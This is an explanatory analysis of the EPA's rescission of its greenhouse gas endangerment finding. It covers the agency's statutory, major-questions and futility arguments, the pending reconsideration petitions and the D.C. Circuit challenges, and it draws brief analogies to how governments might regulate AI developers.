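The EPA originally planned to dispute the science as well. Its 2025 proposal relied on a report by five scientists the Department of Energy had chosen. Other scientists heavily criticized the report, and a federal court found that the department had broken federal transparency law in setting up the group. Mondaq's *EPA's Rescission Of GHG Endangerment Finding Sets Up A High‑Stakes Legal Fight* explains that the EPA dropped the scientific argument after receiving nearly 572,000 comments. The agency said it did not need to resolve the science because it lacked the power to regulate.

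#### Local effects

The EPA now reads section 202(a) to cover only pollution that harms people through "local or regional exposure." It argues that Congress in 1970 was thinking mainly of smog and toxic air, and that greenhouse gases harm people only indirectly, by changing the global climate. It also says its old reading had no limit, because even water vapor might have needed regulation.

Kranz and colleagues reply that the words "local or regional" do not appear in the section. The Act's definition of public welfare also expressly includes effects on climate, though the EPA now takes "climate" to mean local weather. Most importantly, the Supreme Court held in 2007 that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles under this section.

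The EPA tries to avoid that holding by arguing that the Court defined only "air pollutant," not "air pollution." This is hard to reconcile with the Court's instruction to decide whether greenhouse gases "cause or contribute to climate change," in which the Court treated climate change as the pollution problem.

The EPA's best support is Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA (2014), in which the Court accepted that "air pollutant" can have a narrower meaning in other parts of the Act. But that case was about permits for factories and other buildings, where the broad meaning would have required permits for many small sources. The Court contrasted that expansion with the "modest step" of adding greenhouse gases to existing vehicle standards.

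#### Major questions

The EPA also argues that Congress has not clearly authorized it to address something as important as climate change. It relies on West Virginia v. EPA and on Congress's recent decisions to repeal or delay other climate measures.

Kranz and colleagues answer that West Virginia concerned how the EPA could regulate power plants, not whether it could regulate greenhouse gases at all. They add that the Court rejected a similar argument in 2007.

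*Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) calls the EPA's case "weak and unpersuasive" because the Supreme Court rejected the agency's reading of the Clean Air Act in 2007. In Loper Bright, the Court said it was not calling earlier decisions about the meaning of statutes into question. The article argues that if the 2007 decision was wrong, Congress should correct it. This criticism is especially telling because the writer sympathizes with the EPA's reading and once drafted a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, arguing that the Act does not cover climate change.

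That argument is strong in the D.C. Circuit, which has to follow the Supreme Court, but less secure in the Supreme Court, which can overrule its own decisions. All five justices in the 2007 majority have left the Court, while three of the dissenters, Roberts, Thomas and Alito, remain (Nilsen 2026, *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*). Jody Freeman, who co-wrote the 2007 article on expertise and politics, told Nilsen that the administration thinks "they might be able to get five votes."

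#### Futility

The EPA's remaining argument is that regulating vehicles would do almost no good. It used models to estimate that American vehicles would cause about 0.037°C of warming and 1.4 centimeters of sea-level rise by 2100. It called these effects trivial and the costs of regulation immense. The EPA argues that it must consider whether the resulting rules would be worthwhile before making an endangerment finding.

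Critics object that the law requires the EPA to judge first whether emissions contribute to a danger, and to consider cost and technology later, when it designs the standards. The EPA cites Michigan v. EPA (2015), in which the Supreme Court required it to consider cost before regulating toxic emissions from power plants. But that part of the Act requires the EPA to decide whether regulation is "appropriate and necessary," which is a much broader test. In 2007, the Court had also rejected the similar objection to piecemeal regulation.

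Critics also reply that the Court has already accepted the value of small steps. It did so when it decided that Massachusetts could sue, and the EPA can fairly argue that the standing discussion does not settle whether its standards were reasonable. A state may have standing to demand a rule that would slightly reduce its flooding, even if the rule would cost more than it is worth.

The main weakness of the futility argument is that it measures one group of sources against the whole problem, which can make almost any rule on a diffuse harm look useless. About 27 sources that each contributed as much warming as American vehicles would together add a full degree, yet the EPA could dismiss every one of them. Kranz and colleagues object that the EPA presents its modeling and then simply asserts that the effects are negligible. A better test compares the harm a rule prevents with the rule's cost.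 Preventing 1 percent of a $10 trillion harm is worth $100 billion, which may or may not justify the expense.

An agency could easily make the same argument about AI. It could say that one company's deepfakes hardly affect public trust, or that limits on American developers are pointless while developers abroad continue. The first claim just divides the problem into small pieces. The second is stronger if the risk would move abroad, because a rule that drives the same work to another country may not prevent any harm.

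Partial regulation still helps if the risk does not move elsewhere. Suppose two developers, one American and one foreign, each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is just under 4 percent, and a rule that made the American developer perfectly safe would cut it to 2 percent.

The EPA's figures may help its opponents on standing. In the methyl bromide case, the court relied partly on a risk estimate from the agency's own expert. A coastal state could now cite the EPA's estimate of 1.4 centimeters as evidence that vehicle emissions will cause it to lose some land.

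#### What the EPA could lose by winning

The EPA's choice of arguments affects what a later administration could do. If courts accept that the Clean Air Act's best reading excludes climate change, no future EPA can regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles unless Congress changes the law. If the EPA wins only on its futility argument, a later administration could run new models and try again to regulate them.

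An agency that claims to have no power may also let others step in. In American Electric Power v. Connecticut (2011), the Supreme Court blocked certain federal lawsuits against power companies because Congress had given the EPA authority over their emissions. Kranz and colleagues think the rescission could put that protection in doubt and complicate the government's efforts to stop states from suing oil companies. They note that industry largely did not ask for the rescission.

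The same tension could arise with AI. The administration wants to override state AI laws and leave companies lightly regulated. If federal agencies deny petitions by claiming that existing statutes do not cover AI, they make it harder to argue that those statutes displace state law. An agency that denies a petition for policy reasons avoids this problem, but it has to defend the policy.

### The petitions the EPA has not answered

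The EPA introduced its modeling in the final rule, after the comment period had closed. Four sets of challengers therefore petitioned the agency in April 2026 to reconsider the rescission and take comments on the modeling: a coalition of states and local governments, a trade association for electric transportation, a group of health and environmental organizations, and the Service Employees International Union.

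On June 12, the challengers sent the EPA a *Notice of Intent to Sue to Compel Agency Action* (2026). They argue that the EPA based several of its justifications on the results of four models whose assumptions nobody outside the agency had been able to check. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to reconsider a rule if an objection is "of central relevance" and the public had no practical chance to raise it earlier. The challengers say that whether to reconsider is a yes-or-no decision, and they call the delay "patently unreasonable."

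That claim is weak by the usual standards for unreasonable delay, because the oldest petition had been pending for less than two and a half months. The better argument is that the EPA's silence could interfere with the main lawsuit. Under the Clean Air Act, a court normally considers only objections that someone raised during the comment period. A petition for reconsideration is the way to preserve an objection that nobody could have raised then. If the EPA never answers, it can argue that the complaint about its models is not properly before the court.

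The challengers have reserved the right to raise the issue in the main case anyway. A separate suit over the delay requires 180 days' notice, so they could not file one until about December 9, 2026.

The main case is in the D.C. Circuit. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* describes two groups of challengers. Seventeen health and environmental organizations sued on February 18, the day the EPA published the rescission, and a coalition that includes 24 states sued on March 19. Young people are also challenging the rescission.

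The case has moved slowly. On April 22, the court put off asking the parties to propose a schedule for filing their main arguments. Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, reports that it wanted to resolve preliminary motions first. Menton, who supports the rescission, suspects the judges of delaying until a new president can reverse it in 2029. But the challengers had asked for the postponement, to give the EPA time to answer their petitions. In mid-August there was still no schedule, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation.

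On October 5, a panel of the court refused the young challengers' request to suspend the rescission while the case continues (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*). The refusal leaves the rescission in effect but does not decide whether it is lawful. A lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice told Nilsen in February that she expected the litigation to take a few years.
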